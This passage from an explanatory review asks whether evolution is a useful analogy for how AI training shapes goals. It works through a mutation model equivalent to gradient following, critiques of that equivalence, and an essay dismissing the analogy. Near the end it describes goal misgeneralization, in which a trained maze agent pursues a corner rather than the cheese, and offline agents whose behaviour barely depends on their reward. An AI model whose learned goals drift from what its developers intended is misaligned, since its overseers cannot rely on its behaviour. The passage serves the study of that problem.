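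In the simplest model, one parent has two offspring, an exact copy and a mutant, and only one survives to become the next parent. Suppose the genome consists of two numbers, and fitness rises by 3 for each unit increase in the first and by 1 for each unit increase in the second. A mutation moves each number up or down by 0.01, and the mutant's chance of survival is one half plus its fitness advantage over the copy.

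| Change in first number | Change in second number | Mutant's advantage | Mutant's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.04 | 54% |
| +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.02 | 52% |
| −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 | 48% |
| −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 46% |

If all four mutations are equally likely, the first number changes on average by 0.01 × (0.54 + 0.52 − 0.48 − 0.46) / 4 = 0.0003 per generation, and the second by 0.0001. Changes in this 3 to 1 ratio point exactly in the direction of steepest increase in fitness, so the population follows the gradient even though nothing calculated it.

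The agreement holds only for the average. In any one generation the first number stays put or jumps by 0.01, which is more than thirty times the average change. The steady drift takes over 500 generations to outweigh the typical random wandering. Gradient descent can take the same step in one go.

The proof also assumes very small mutations, equally likely in every direction, and a fitness function that never changes. Its proponent grants that real selection breaks all of these assumptions to some degree. He thinks selection resembles gradient descent locally but over longer periods is more like a population of systems training against one another. His models leave out learning during life and conflicts between genes.

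A critic objected to calling even the simple model equivalent to stochastic gradient descent, the version developers use. That method estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, so its noise comes from the data. If every example pushes two parameters in the same direction, both up for some examples and both down for others, the pushes can cancel on average. Gradient descent on small batches will still move the two parameters up and down together. In the mutation model they wander independently, because selection there depends only on the average. The critic added that almost any local search that treats all directions alike will follow the gradient if its steps are small enough, which makes the result less surprising. The proponent replied that one could add varying environments to the model to serve as the data, but conceded that he hadn't shown the noise to be the same.

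*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* makes the more limited claim that a class of algorithms inspired by a biological model of how mutations affect fitness is formally equivalent to stochastic gradient descent "in certain settings". It also uses experiments on large networks to apply lessons from each method to the other.

The equivalence has limited bearing on the argument from evolution because it concerns how a process searches, while Pope's objection concerns what the adjusted numbers represent. Two identical searches can produce very different results if one adjusts a genome that grows a learner and the other adjusts the learner's connections directly. The proof's proponent largely agrees. He compares a genome to the settings and reward signals of a training run, and expects specific evidence about networks to override the analogy quite easily.

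### Evidence from AI systems themselves

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 essay, accepts that a broad analogy with evolution may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI in 2005. It argues that the analogy is now almost no use, because researchers can train a system by whatever method interests them and see how it behaves on new inputs. The essay compares this to estimating the casualties of a particular war, where the average of all past wars is almost no use to someone who can look at the war itself.

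The essay also reports a failed prediction. In 2015 its author expected any AI that behaved even remotely intelligently to have easily observed goals, as intelligent animals do, but later systems could hold a conversation while showing little sign of goals. Conversation may be the wrong place to look for them, though, since developers now train many systems to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

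Defenders of the analogy reply that it has predicted other things besides disaster. A species adapted to a narrow niche does badly outside it, much as a network that fits its training data too closely does badly on new data. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic lose out to ordinary bacteria when the drug is absent, and networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs generally perform worse overall. Sceptics answer that people noticed these parallels only after the fact, and that comparisons with the brain have contributed far more to the design of networks. The sceptics seem right that the analogy is a poor guide to details. If it is useful at all, it is for showing that selecting for X need not produce something that wants X.

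Experiments now support that point without relying on biology. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated mouse trained to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still went to the upper right. This is a real example of the failure that Hubinger and colleagues had imagined, in which an agent learns to seek red things instead of doors.

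A commenter on Sotala's post argues that the mouse behaved consistently, because training had reinforced trips to the upper right and it kept making them. The commenter proposes predicting a system from the behaviour that training reinforced, instead of comparing a supposed true objective of the process with a supposed true goal of the product. This applies Sotala's view of human drives to AI. It explains the mouse's behaviour well after the event, but following the cheese would have been just as consistent with training, because every reinforced trip led to both the corner and the cheese. To predict which the mouse would do, researchers need to know which of the two patterns a network learns more easily, or move the cheese during training.

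*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows a looser connection between reward and result. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try things for itself. The researchers replaced the true rewards in the record with zeros, or with their negatives, which made good actions count as bad. On many standard datasets, the agents still learned to perform well and safely. Agents trained on negated rewards should have done terribly, so the record must have shaped them more than the reward did. According to the paper, agents that learn by acting are much more sensitive to the choice of reward.

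In these settings, at least, the written objective was a poor guide to behaviour. The mouse did not do what the researchers wanted even though its reward was correct, while the offline agents often did what was wanted even with a wrong reward. The mouse is also the existence proof that Hubinger and colleagues hoped to get from humans. Because someone wrote down its reward, we can use it without settling whether natural selection has an objective. But both experiments date from 2023 or earlier and used small agents on simple tasks. We cannot use them to estimate how far the goals of a large language model might drift, because such a model learns from far more varied data than a set of mazes.
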